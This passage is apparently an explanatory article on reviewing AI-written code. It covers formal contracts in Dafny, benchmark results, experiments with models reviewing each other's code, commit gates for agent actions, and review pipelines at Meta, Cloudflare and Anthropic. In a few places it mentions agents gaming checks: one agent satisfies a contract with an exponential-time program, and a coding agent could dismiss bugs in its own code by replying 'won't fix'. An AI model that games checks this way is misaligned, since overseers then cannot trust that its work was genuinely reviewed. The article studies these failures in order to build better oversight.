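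Mozilla had already fuzzed Firefox for years, so the bugs that fuzzers find easily were mostly gone, and the sevenfold difference doesn't show that models are seven times as good as fuzzers. The model also relied on a harness, built on Mozilla's fuzzing infrastructure, that could create and run test cases. Earlier models that only read the code had raised too many false alarms to be practical, and Mozilla credits the improvement to both the harness and better models.

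### What a proof establishes

Formal verification proves that a program meets a contract for every valid input. The contract has a precondition, which says what inputs are valid, and a postcondition, which says what the result must be. For the hire firm, the contract says that if the return date isn't before the collection date, the function returns the number of days from Monday to Friday that fall on or after the collection date and before the return date. The result is therefore:

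result = |{d : start ≤ d < end and weekday(d) < 5}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of days in this set". The formula makes same-day hires free, so the firm has to decide whether that is right before anyone relies on the contract.

In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the function could look like this. Days are whole numbers, and day 0 is a Monday.

```dafny
function Weekdays(start: int, stop: int): int
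  requires start <= stop
  decreases stop - start
{
  if start == stop then 0
  else Weekdays(start, stop - 1)
       + (if (stop - 1) % 7 < 5 then 1 else 0)
}

method WorkingDays(start: int, end: int) returns (count: int)
  requires start <= end
  ensures count == Weekdays(start, end)
{
  count := 0;
  var day := start;
  while day < end
    invariant start <= day <= end
    invariant count == Weekdays(start, day)
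  {
    if day % 7 < 5 { count := count + 1; }
    day := day + 1;
  }
}
```

`Weekdays` expresses the formula, counting from `start` up to but not including `stop`. The method's `requires` and `ensures` lines form its contract. The `invariant` lines are annotations that must be true before and after every pass of the loop. Before the first pass, `day` equals `start` and the count is zero, so both invariants are true. Each pass adds one to the count if `day` is a weekday and then moves to the next day, so they stay true. When the loop ends, `day` equals `end`, and the second invariant becomes the result the contract requires.

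A writer that counts the return day would change three lines:

| | Firm's rule | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Promised result | `Weekdays(start, end)` | `Weekdays(start, end + 1)` |
| Loop continues while | `day < end` | `day <= end` |
| Range of `day` | `start <= day <= end` | `start <= day <= end + 1` |

The same argument proves the second version. When its loop ends, `day` equals `end + 1`, so the count again matches the contract. The verifier would expose the bug only if the faulty loop were paired with the firm's contract. The proof would then fail, because the count would be one too high whenever the return date was a weekday.

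Nobody has to trust the model that writes the annotations, because a false invariant makes the proof fail. Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, checks finished proofs with a small kernel. Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus rely on more software, including an automatic solver. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes that people should read only data such as performance measurements and the contracts between modules. It estimates, without measuring it, that this would cut the human attention spent on review by more than 90%. A shared misreading could then survive mainly in the contracts.

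A proof also covers only what the contract specifies. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes satisfy a contract with an exponential-time program because the contract doesn't limit running time.

### How often models can produce verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested models available in September 2025. The table gives the best result by a single model on each set of tasks.

| Tasks | Language | Success rate |
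|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, 782 programs with missing annotations | Dafny | 89.2% |
| Verina, 157 short problems | Dafny | 76.4% |
| Verina, 157 short problems | Verus | 30.7% |
| FVAPPS, 4,006 problems | Lean | 38.0% |

DafnyBench is easier than writing verified code from scratch because the program already exists. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the best score in the original DafnyBench study as about 68%, so models had improved considerably since then. But the low Verus results on the Verina problems show that success in one language doesn't guarantee success in another.

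Newer models do much better in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 short problems. In the original study, the best system wrote and proved a correct program for 14 of them. The best of the three agents did so for 92.3% of the problems with a sound contract. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on whole repositories, and counts one as solved only if the agent proves every contract. This rule also makes sense for review, because a missing proof may mean that the code is wrong.

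### Wrong and empty contracts

In the same audit, Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written contracts were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. The descriptions of another 13 problems could validly be read differently from the contract, as with "between". A contract therefore needs testing even if a person wrote it.

Models often write faulty contracts too. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 581 programming problems and asked only for the contracts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, other leading models got 51–58%, and open models got 22–26%. Models often failed to write a faithful contract for problems they could solve in ordinary code. Some contracts omitted assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and others rejected correct ones.

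Showing a model faulty code appears to be as risky when it writes contracts as when it writes tests. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), three models each received a requirement and an incorrect program, and each wrote a contract that matched the requirement only about a quarter of the time. Stronger models wrote more contracts that the tools accepted, but faithfulness did not improve as much. A team should therefore settle the contract before the writer starts on the code.

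A contract can also fail to distinguish correct code from faulty code. For example, "the function returns a whole number" may be true of both versions. A precondition that no input can meet, such as a return date both before and after the collection date, is worse because every program satisfies the contract. Contracts that are true but too weak may be a bigger problem than trivial ones. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures in Dafny and classified 60 as weak contracts, 51 as unprovable and only 4 as trivial.

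### Testing a contract

Agarwal and colleagues turned contracts into programs that could accept or reject particular inputs and outputs. They then ran four kinds of test, which would look like this for the hire firm:

| The contract should | Example | Fault that the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a valid input | Monday 5 to Friday 9 October | An impossible or overly strict precondition |
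| Reject an invalid input | A return date before the collection date | A missing precondition |
| Accept a correct result | Four days for that hire | A misread or overly strict postcondition |
| Reject a wrong result | Five days for that hire | A misread or weak postcondition |

The contract containing the writer's misreading would fail the last two tests. The contract "Returns a whole number" would pass the third but fail the fourth. The examples need to be demanding, because the measured success rate fell when the researchers added more varied tests. Inputs that human competitors had designed to break each other's programs revealed faults that the official tests missed. When a language model judged the contracts instead, it missed 26% of the failures the tests caught.

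A team can test a contract on wrong results, which it can generate by running programs it knows to be bad. For example, it could replace `<` with `<=` in a correct function and check that the contract rejects the output for a hire from Monday to Friday. Testing the output is better than attempting a proof, because a proof can fail just because an annotation is missing. As in mutation testing, someone who knows the firm's rule has to say which program is bad.

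*AfterVibe* (2026) uses a weaker test for informal specifications, which treats a specification as correct if a model can regenerate equivalent code from it. "Count working days, including both dates" would pass, because it would reproduce the faulty function. The test can show that a description is complete, but not that the code does what the firm wanted.

Translating the contract back into English makes it easier to compare with the request. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model translates a contract without seeing the requirement, and a second judges whether the translation and the requirement mean the same thing. As with RETRACE, which infers the problem from the patch, the comparison exposes the misreading only if the judge has the firm's rule. But a manager at the firm could also spot the mistake by reading the translation, without knowing Dafny.

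## Using a different model as reviewer

Fresh sessions, better documents, more specific instructions and independent tests can all be used with the model that wrote the code. Another company's model also has different weights, and it is easy to add. For example, Song notes that OpenAI publishes a plug-in for calling its coding agent, Codex, from inside Anthropic's Claude Code.

A new reviewer model can lower the conditional miss rate by being more able or by making errors that are more independent of the writer's. In the earlier example, the first reviewer missed 74% of the writer's bugs. A more able reviewer that halved the miss rate for both types of bug would miss 37%. The reviewer with the opposite strengths missed only 26%, although it was no more able overall. Only the second improvement comes from independence. A team could get the first by using the more able model for everything,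 including the writing. Most experiments change ability and independence together, so the two effects have to be separated when interpreting the results.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other's programs

Xiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Each model then reviewed both models' drafts in separate calls, without running any code, and returned a finished program each time.

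| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed, of 116 | Failed drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 | | | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 |
| Claude | None | 106 | | | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 |

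Both reviewers significantly improved GPT-5.5's results, and GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's significantly worse.

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own failed drafts, nearly two thirds, so a reviewer that shares the writer's weights can still catch many of the writer's bugs. Claude repaired five more, but the repair counts alone don't establish that it was better at fixing these drafts. Even in the case most favorable to Claude, where it repaired the same 21 drafts and five others, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as five to nil about 6% of the time.

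A reviewer can also repair a program without finding a bug in it. One of Claude's repairs only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing software from reading the program. A reviewer that has to return a finished program can overlook a bug and still fix it by solving the problem again from scratch. GPT-5.5 solved 72% of the problems on its first attempt, so a second attempt would presumably have solved some of the rest. The experiment never had GPT-5.5 try again without seeing its draft, so it's unclear how much of its success came from reviewing.

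The same doubt applies to Claude's reviews. Claude passed 106 problems when it wrote the programs itself and 104 when it started from GPT-5.5's drafts, at nearly twice the cost. A team would therefore get roughly the same improvement, from 83 to 104, by giving the problems to the stronger model in the first place. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of who reviews whom because the two models had different starting scores. They also cite Olausson and colleagues, who found the largest gains when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's code.

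Claude's ten failed drafts are a better test of independence because the outside reviewer, GPT-5.5, was the weaker model. If GPT-5.5 had very different blind spots, it might have repaired bugs that Claude couldn't, but each model repaired three drafts. Ten drafts are far too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Why the outside reviewer broke working code

GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's working programs, compared with 7% of its own. Claude broke 6% of GPT-5.5's and 3% of its own. GPT-5.5 broke one of Claude's programs by replacing a working method for finding medians with one that failed, and one of its own by deleting a check needed for an unusual case. From reading such examples, Xiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to start over when it is unsure, while Claude keeps the structure and changes one detail. They didn't count how often either happened.

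The difficulty of the problems probably contributed too. Claude solved at least 23 problems that GPT-5.5 had failed, so GPT-5.5 was often reviewing correct answers to problems it couldn't solve. A weaker reviewer with permission to rewrite the code can turn many correct answers into wrong ones.

The prompt made rewriting more likely because it had the reviewer look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and included no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding such a step. If GPT-5.5 had returned comments instead of programs, its 13 mistakes would have been false alarms, which Claude or a test could have rejected.

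### Cancelling out ability

The four reviewed pairings allow a rough estimate of what mixing models contributes by itself. The two mixed pairings together include each writer once and each reviewer once, and so do the two same-model pairings. If a better writer or reviewer adds the same amount whatever it is paired with, ability cancels when one total is subtracted from the other:

effect of mixing = ½ [(89.7 + 82.8) − (84.5 + 91.4)] = −1.7 points

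In whole programs, the mixed pairings passed 200 of 232 and the same-model pairings passed 204. A difference of four could easily be chance, and the assumption about ability is doubtful when Claude's scores are already close to the maximum. Still, this is the comparison that bears on independence, and it shows no sign of a benefit. The blog experiment on personas found that reviewers were more likely to detect a bug when they used a different model from the writer, but its figures need checking.

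A model's preference for its own work is one reason to expect an outside reviewer to help, but early studies of this preference confused bias with ability, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) avoids much of this problem by offering models fixes that a program had already verified. It tests whether a model is less willing to accept a fix to its own draft than a fresh model would be, and found little or no such reluctance. In *Style, Not Self*, DeepSeek chose the other model's code over its own 62–72% of the time. These tests had models choose or accept code and text, so they don't show which reviewer would find more bugs.

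Using a model from a different company doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared Google's Gemma with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen as judges of factual claims. The larger Qwen model's errors were more like Gemma's than like the smaller Qwen model's. Adding a second-stage judge helped most when its errors were least like the first judge's. The gain was 10 points in that case and 3 points when the errors were most alike. But the paper tested only six combinations, and the most useful differences came from pairing a model that often avoided a definite verdict with one that was decisive.

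### What outside models found among the planted errors

In the experiment with 150 planted errors, the best outside reviewer, GPT-5.4, had an F1 of about 32%. The writer's own model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an F1 of 28.6% when it reviewed in a fresh session. The difference is not significant, whether or not GPT-5.4 saw the original request, but Song cautions that this doesn't prove the two models are equal.

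Claude's higher F1 on code (40.7% against GPT-5.4's 37.2%) came from its much higher precision (46.9% against 35.6%), though GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors (40.0% against 36.7%). On the tutorials, by contrast, every outside reviewer scored higher than every form of same-model review, with F1 between 30% and 42% against 17–25%. Song didn't test these differences for significance, but they suggest that an outside model's advantage on documentation may not carry over to code.

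Outside reviewers also raised false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. A keyword search attributed 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to such gaps. In 136 of those, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool specific to the writer's model did not exist. Reviewers trained before a library's latest release would probably make similar mistakes.

The case for mixing models looks stronger when two reviews are combined:

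| Two reviews | Planted errors that at least one review found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 | 82 of 145 (57%) |

The mixed pair has a significant advantage of 14 points over two Claude reviews (95% confidence interval 7 to 22). Its 4-point advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews (−2 to 10) is not significant. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews together, so much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews could come from replacing one of them with a better reviewer. Luck may also have helped, because the mixed pair used the best of Claude's three fresh-session reviews, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 to 87.

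The counts for the mixed pair also show how far the two reviewers were from independent.

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

If the two reviewers had found errors independently, they would have found about 56 × 64 / 150 = 24 errors in common and missed about 54 in common. They actually found 35 in common and missed 65 in common. GPT-5.4 found 63% of the errors that Claude found but only 31% of those Claude missed. A team that knew only GPT-5.4's overall rate of 43% would expect it to find 40 of the 94 errors that Claude missed, but it found only 29.

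The most likely explanation is that some errors are easier for any model to find. Song's matching program may add to the overlap, because it can credit both reviewers for commenting on the right line even if neither identified the error. Because all the errors were planted, the figures don't show whether Claude is especially likely to miss its own errors.

Chance differences can easily look like a benefit in small experiments. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested a code-review system that combines models from different developers on eight cases, three times each. One review pass found the planted bug in 14 of the 24 runs. With a second pass, the system found it in 18 runs when that pass could see the findings of the other developer's model, and in 22 when it couldn't. The increase from 14 to 22 appears significant if the 24 runs are treated as independent (p = 0.017), but not if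 the test accounts for there being only eight different cases (p = 0.06). Two versions of the system used identical prompts in the first pass, yet one found 15 bugs in that pass and the other found 20.

### More independent, or only stricter?

A new reviewer can also catch more bugs just because it rejects more code. Song found a hint of this in older public data on errors in AI responses. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by another model raised the detection rate for one writer and lowered it for the other, and the false-alarm rate moved in the same direction each time.

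*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a similar case in mathematics, in which AI agents tried to solve an open problem and models from different developers checked their attempts. In three of twelve cases, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT rejected. The paper credits the diversity of the checkers with blocking these attempts. But GPT never approved anything, so it would have blocked all three on its own. The results can't show whether GPT judged the proofs better or was just stricter.

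The newest models differ a lot in how strictly they review code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review code changes written by the same ten models for real Python projects. They paired each wrong implementation with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers weren't told which model had written the code. The three OpenAI models rejected 41–58% of the correct implementations, while the other seven, from Anthropic, Zhipu and Moonshot, accepted 77–95% of the wrong ones.

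Youden's J measures how well a reviewer separates wrong code from correct code. It is the share of wrong code the reviewer rejects minus the share of correct code it rejects, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect reviewer scores 1. None of the ten models scored above 0.15, and on average their verdicts were right 53% of the time. A team that switched from a Claude reviewer to a GPT reviewer would probably catch more bugs and might attribute that to the new reviewer's independence, but on this evidence the new reviewer would also reject around half of the correct code.

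These results are much worse than those of Xiang and colleagues, probably because the bugs were harder to find. The writers in this experiment could run code and usually submitted a change only after their own tests had passed, so they had removed the more obvious bugs. Different models' remaining failures also overlapped. When the ten models worked through 280 series of 20 requests, all ten failed to complete the same 16% of the series on the first attempt, and all ten completed another 16%. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one series would have fallen into either group.

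Models from the same company can also differ widely as reviewers. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models the same 90 patches for Django, a web framework. Various coding agents had written the patches. All 90 had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong. The reviewers could search the project and run their own tests. The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

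| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The smallest model at high effort accepted fewer wrong patches than the largest at low effort. Greater strictness doesn't explain much of this, because across all settings the reviewers raised only 27 false alarms in 315 reviews of correct patches. Someone comparing two companies' models at different effort settings could therefore mistake the effect of extra work for the effect of independence. The exact figures are uncertain because, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check something that the original request didn't require. Without those patches, the effect of effort is no longer significant for any of the models.

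### A second model or a second source of evidence

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares changing the model with changing the evidence it sees. The study tested actions proposed by AI agents, such as restarting a job or changing who has access to a system, rather than code review. An action went ahead only if two checks both judged it safe. The first check always used the same small model and a copy of the data from the same source as the agent's. The researchers varied the second check. The table shows how many of 849 unsafe actions got through.

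| Second check | Data with the same origin | Independent copy of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Using an independent copy of the data cut unsafe approvals by 40.9 percentage points, while using a different model cut them by 11.3. A different model helped less because it still read the same data. If a manager has withdrawn permission for an action but the shared data still shows it, any model that reads that data will tend to approve the action, however different its weights are. In scenarios where the shared data was out of date, two different models that relied on it approved 81.7% of unsafe actions, compared with 7.3% when one of them read the independent copy. When every source was unreliable, the rate with the independent copy rose to 41.4%.

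The size of the difference depends on which faults were tested, and the researchers deliberately put most of them in the data. But they also replaced the models with simple rules whose errors were independent by design. Two such checkers still approved 65.9% of unsafe actions when they shared a source, compared with 22.8% when they didn't. Even fully independent checkers therefore can't fix a mistake in the evidence they both rely on.

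Even the 11.3 points may come more from the second model's strictness than from its independence. On the shared data, the second model (Phi-4-mini) rejected 31% of safe actions, while the first (Qwen3-4B) rejected 12%. The published error rates give a d′ of 0.50 for Qwen and 0.14 for Phi on that data, so Phi was worse at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. Giving Qwen the independent data instead raised its d′ to 0.95.

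Better evidence helps only a reviewer that can use it. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions about financial tables, the advantage disappeared. Qwen approved 17% of wrong answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. Both models were very small, and larger ones might do better. In another test, the researchers had a real database check the complete safety condition itself at the moment of each change, and no unsafe action got through in 216 trials.

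Code reviewers can also share data. If two reviewers from different companies both read that the working-days function counts both dates "as requested", they are relying on the same mistaken source. The firm's billing rule, or a test based on it, would be an independent source. No comparable experiment appears to have measured the two effects in code review, so the 41 and 11 points shouldn't be applied to it.

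## Assembling and testing a review process

A team setting up AI review has to decide which measures to apply to every change and which to save for changes where a missed bug would do serious damage. The table lists the measures roughly in order of how much time and money they typically take, starting with the least. This order is a judgement, and it might be different for a team with slow builds or cheap access to a second model.

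| Measure | Extra cost | Shared misses it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, type checker, analyser and existing tests on a clean copy | Minutes of computing | Mistakes that break a fixed rule or a working feature |
| Fresh session with fixed instructions | One short review | Bugs the model would recognise in someone else's code |
| Named checks drawn from the writer's past bugs | Upkeep of a list | Mistakes the model can recognise but doesn't look for |
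| Approved examples, with the author's account held back | A few minutes of a manager's time per feature | Misread or ambiguous requests |
| Protected tests written from the specification | Another session, plus time spent on wrong tests | Misreadings that look plausible in the code |
| Fuzzing and property-based tests | Computing time and some set-up | Failures on inputs that no reader thinks of |
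| Reviewer on a different model | Another review and more false alarms to sort | Bugs that come from one model's weights |
| Proof, or a full human review | Hours of skilled work | Whatever the contract covers, or whatever the person knows that no document contains |

The approved examples deserve the most care because the protected tests, the second model and the proof all depend on them.

### A small arrangement

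The hire firm might have one developer, one coding agent and a manager who knows the billing rules. This process would probably be enough:

1. Before the writer starts, the manager approves a few examples, such as "Monday 5 October to Friday 9 October 2026 is four days". The writer can read them but can't change them.
2. The writer makes the change, adds its own tests and describes what it did.
3. A script compiles a clean copy and runs the type checker, an analyser, the existing tests and the approved examples. If anything fails, the writer has to fix it before the firm pays for a review.
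4. A fresh session with fixed instructions reviews the change. It sees the request, the examples, the named checks and the repository, but not the writer's description or the project's history. It can run code in a disposable copy, but it can't edit the project.
5. The script saves the findings, then shows the session the description so that it can check the writer's claims.
6. The writer fixes or disputes each finding, and the script repeats step 3. After two rounds, the developer settles whatever remains.
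7. The developer decides whether to merge the change. Any question about what the firm wants goes to the manager.

The developer should still read the code when a change affects money, permissions or stored data. One model can both write and review the code here. Until the firm has measured what its reviewer misses, it can't tell whether a second model would be worth the cost.

### An arrangement for high-stakes code

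Software that takes payments or controls access justifies more separation:

| Participant | Sees | May run | May edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the requirement (a person) | Everything | Anything | Specification and expected outputs |
| Writer | Specification, repository, and the input and result of each failure | Its own tests | The change and its own tests |
| Test session | Specification and function names at first, the code later | Tests on a disposable copy | Protected tests until they are frozen, then only additional tests |
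| Two reviewers on different models | Code, specification and repository, but not each other's findings | Code on a disposable copy | Their own findings |
| Checking session | One finding at a time, with the code and specification | The same | Its verdict on the finding |
| Approver (a person who didn't brief the writer) | Everything, including rejected findings | Anything | The decision to merge |

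The steps would run in this order:

1. A session lists what the specification leaves open, and the owner answers with examples.
2. The test session writes the protected tests, and the owner approves the expected outputs.
3. The writer makes the change.
4. A script runs the compiler, analysers, fuzzers and protected tests in an environment the writer can't alter.
5. Both reviewers work separately, and the script saves their findings.
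6. The checking session marks each finding as confirmed, contradicted or undecided. It can't delete any.
7. The writer makes repairs. The script repeats step 4 on the final version, and a fresh session reviews the repairs for regressions.
8. The approver reads the change, the undecided findings and a sample of the contradicted ones, then decides.

The reviewers in step 5 shouldn't see each other's findings because a model may adopt a conclusion it could have rejected. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models proposed answers to problems in logic, arithmetic and science. The models accepted wrong answers more readily when they were already inclined to make the same mistake. On one kind of logic problem, they used 93–100% of the answers they had correctly judged invalid in a separate check. The experiments didn't involve code review, but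 they are a reason to let a failing test decide, wherever possible, whether a finding is right.

The approver's decision must also control the merge. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the rejected action, from an effective gate, which blocks the action. A team can test this by rejecting a harmless change and then trying to merge it.

### How large firms have arranged it

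Meta lets some code changes through without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that sorts changes by who or what wrote them. If a fixed program makes the same mechanical edit in many places, engineers approve the program once. An AI-written change must pass fixed rules, a model that predicts the risk of an incident, and an AI reviewer. The AI reviewer has to put every part of the change in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. RADAR sends the change to a person if there is any sign of risk.

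Meta also considers the track records of its runbooks, the stored prompts its coding agent works from, each for one type of task. A runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no production incidents in 60 days and engineers have seldom reverted or rejected them. Changes from runbooks with a strong record can be merged if they fall in the safest 50% by predicted risk, while changes from other qualifying runbooks must fall in the safest 20%. Meta excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that nobody automates changes to the testing system without human oversight. Approved changes wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them.

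RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. Engineers reverted its changes a third as often as other changes, and its changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the usual rate. But Meta selected these changes because they looked safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. A fairer test would send a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the two groups. The reported reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change is also impossible, because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

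Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses AI review alongside human review. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialist reviewers, for subjects such as security and performance, and a coordinator that merges and filters their findings. Small changes get fewer reviewers, but any change to security-related files gets the full set. The coordinator can block a merge, but it approves a change that has only one warning. A person can override the coordinator by commenting "break glass", which happened on 0.6% of changes in the first month. People have little to override in a system that favours approval, so the low rate doesn't show that the reviewers were accurate.

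The average Cloudflare review cost $1.19, and the median one took under four minutes. Each change averaged 2.7 reviews, or a little over $3. To save money, the seven specialist reviewers all read one shared summary of the change's context instead of each getting a separate copy. If that summary includes a mistaken description by the AI that wrote the code, all seven will read it. The coordinator also treats a finding as resolved if the developer replies "won't fix". A team whose coding agent answers review comments should block that reply, or the agent could dismiss bugs in its own code.

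Anthropic's system also runs several agents on each change, then tries to verify the bugs they report. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the average review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15–25. That is more than ten times the Cloudflare average cost. The share of Anthropic's changes that get substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Neither company has published the share of bugs its reviewers miss, so it is impossible to tell whether the more expensive reviews catch a larger share.

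The system leaves approval to a person. But the publisher O'Reilly reports that for most changes this person only skims for obvious problems and design violations, assuming the agents have already checked whether the code works. Human approval then provides little protection against a bug that both the writer and the reviewing agents missed. OpenAI's AI reviewer examines every internal change and gets positive reactions from developers over 80% of the time, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that developers may rely on it too much.

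Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that when a review finds the same mistake twice, the team should add a correction to a notes file that later reviews read. It also recommends that a technical lead rate the findings once a month. Both practices help with known mistakes, but coding sessions read the same notes, so a person should approve each entry because a wrong one could mislead both the coding AI and the reviewing AI.

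### Accepted comments and missed bugs

Most companies report what developers did with the reviewer's comments, and the results vary widely. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, on public projects. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, often because the comments were wrong, redundant or out of scope. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* cites a rate of about 40% for a Google tool that checks code against written best practices. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) reports acceptance rates of 84% for C and C++ and 71% for Java in a one-week trial of a security reviewer on one production line.

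These numbers aren't comparable, because each study counts something different. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault are separate events. At Beko, an appliance manufacturer, 73.8% of automated comments were marked as resolved, but some of those faults may remain. Some tools close discussions automatically.

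The acceptance rate doesn't measure shared misses, because a missed bug produces no comment to accept. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective analysis in which automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That implies it would have missed about two thirds, which is closer to the measure needed. These bugs had all escaped earlier checks, so they were probably harder to find than most. Anthropic also attributes the code to its engineers, so the result isn't a conditional miss rate for Claude reviewing its own work.

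### Collecting cases for a test

A team therefore has to measure its own process. It can collect real bugs from user reports, changes that engineers reverted, and changes that failed tests the writer didn't influence. For each bug, the team should restore the project to its state before the fix and remove the later history so the reviewer can't look up the answer. It should also keep the writer's original description of the change, so that it can compare reviews done with and without that description.

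Planted bugs supply test cases for serious faults that have rarely occurred. Each buggy change, real or planted, needs a corrected version that differs only in the fix. Kwon used such pairs for most cases in the code-review experiment described earlier, so the difference between the two versions defined the right answer without relying on any reviewer's output.

The proportions in the test set matter too. In an example from Jarmak, 950 of every 1,000 items are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 of each kind measures detection better but exaggerates precision, the share of flags that are right. If a reviewer flags 30 of the 40 defective items and 4 of the 40 routine ones, 88% of those flags are right. At the real proportions,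 it would flag 15 defective items and 95 routine ones per 1,000, and 14% of those flags would be right.

The team should use one part of the set to improve its instructions and keep the rest for the final test, because a list of checks drawn from 20 past bugs will look good when tested on the same 20 bugs.

### Changing one thing at a time

Each comparison should change only one aspect of the review:

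| What changes | What to hold constant | What else could explain a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Role, such as adding named checks | Model, documents, tools and spending limit | A lower threshold for reporting faults, or a longer search |
| Context, such as hiding the description | Specification, instructions, model and tools | Changes to other documents at the same time |
| Tools, such as allowing tests | Documents, model and time limit | Access to more of the repository |
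| Model | Instructions, effort setting, documents and tools | Greater ability or strictness |

To compare two models, the team should have both write code and both review it. This helps the team tell whether a reviewer catches more bugs because its errors differ from the writer's or because it is better at reviewing. Once the team has chosen its measures, it should test the complete process against the original one, because two measures that each help on their own may catch the same bugs.

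For every run, the team should record:

- **Misses, false alarms and regressions:** with false alarms counted in buggy and correct changes alike.
- **Dropped findings:** everything that a filter or coordinator removed, with the reason.
- **Failed sessions:** reviews that crashed, timed out or returned nothing.
- **Cost:** computing costs and the time that people spent.

Dropped findings are easy to overlook. Suppose reviewers report 20 real bugs and 20 false ones, and a filter removes 5 of the real bugs and 15 of the false ones. Precision rises from 50% to 75%, but nobody learns that the filter discarded five real bugs. Kwon's system can't finish until it has reopened and audited its dropped findings. Kwon notes that OpenCodeReview's filter, by contrast, keeps no list or count of what it removes.

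A failed session can also look like a clean review. In one of Kwon's runs, every reviewer failed, and the log correctly recorded the empty list of findings as "unreviewed". Another tool in the experiment returned nothing in 7 of 24 runs. If a team treats such runs as approvals, unreviewed code will pass.

The team also has to check whoever or whatever grades the findings. Kwon used a language model as the grader and tested it on 12 true findings and 12 that Kwon had altered to be false. It rejected all the false ones and accepted 11 of the true ones. That is reassuring, but because the test included only 12 false findings, the grader could still accept up to about a quarter of such findings in the long run.

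### Why repeats don't replace cases

Kwon's experiment shows why three runs on each of eight programs don't amount to 24 cases. The table gives how many of the three runs on each program found the bug with one review pass, and with a second pass that had no access to another model's findings.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
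| Two passes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

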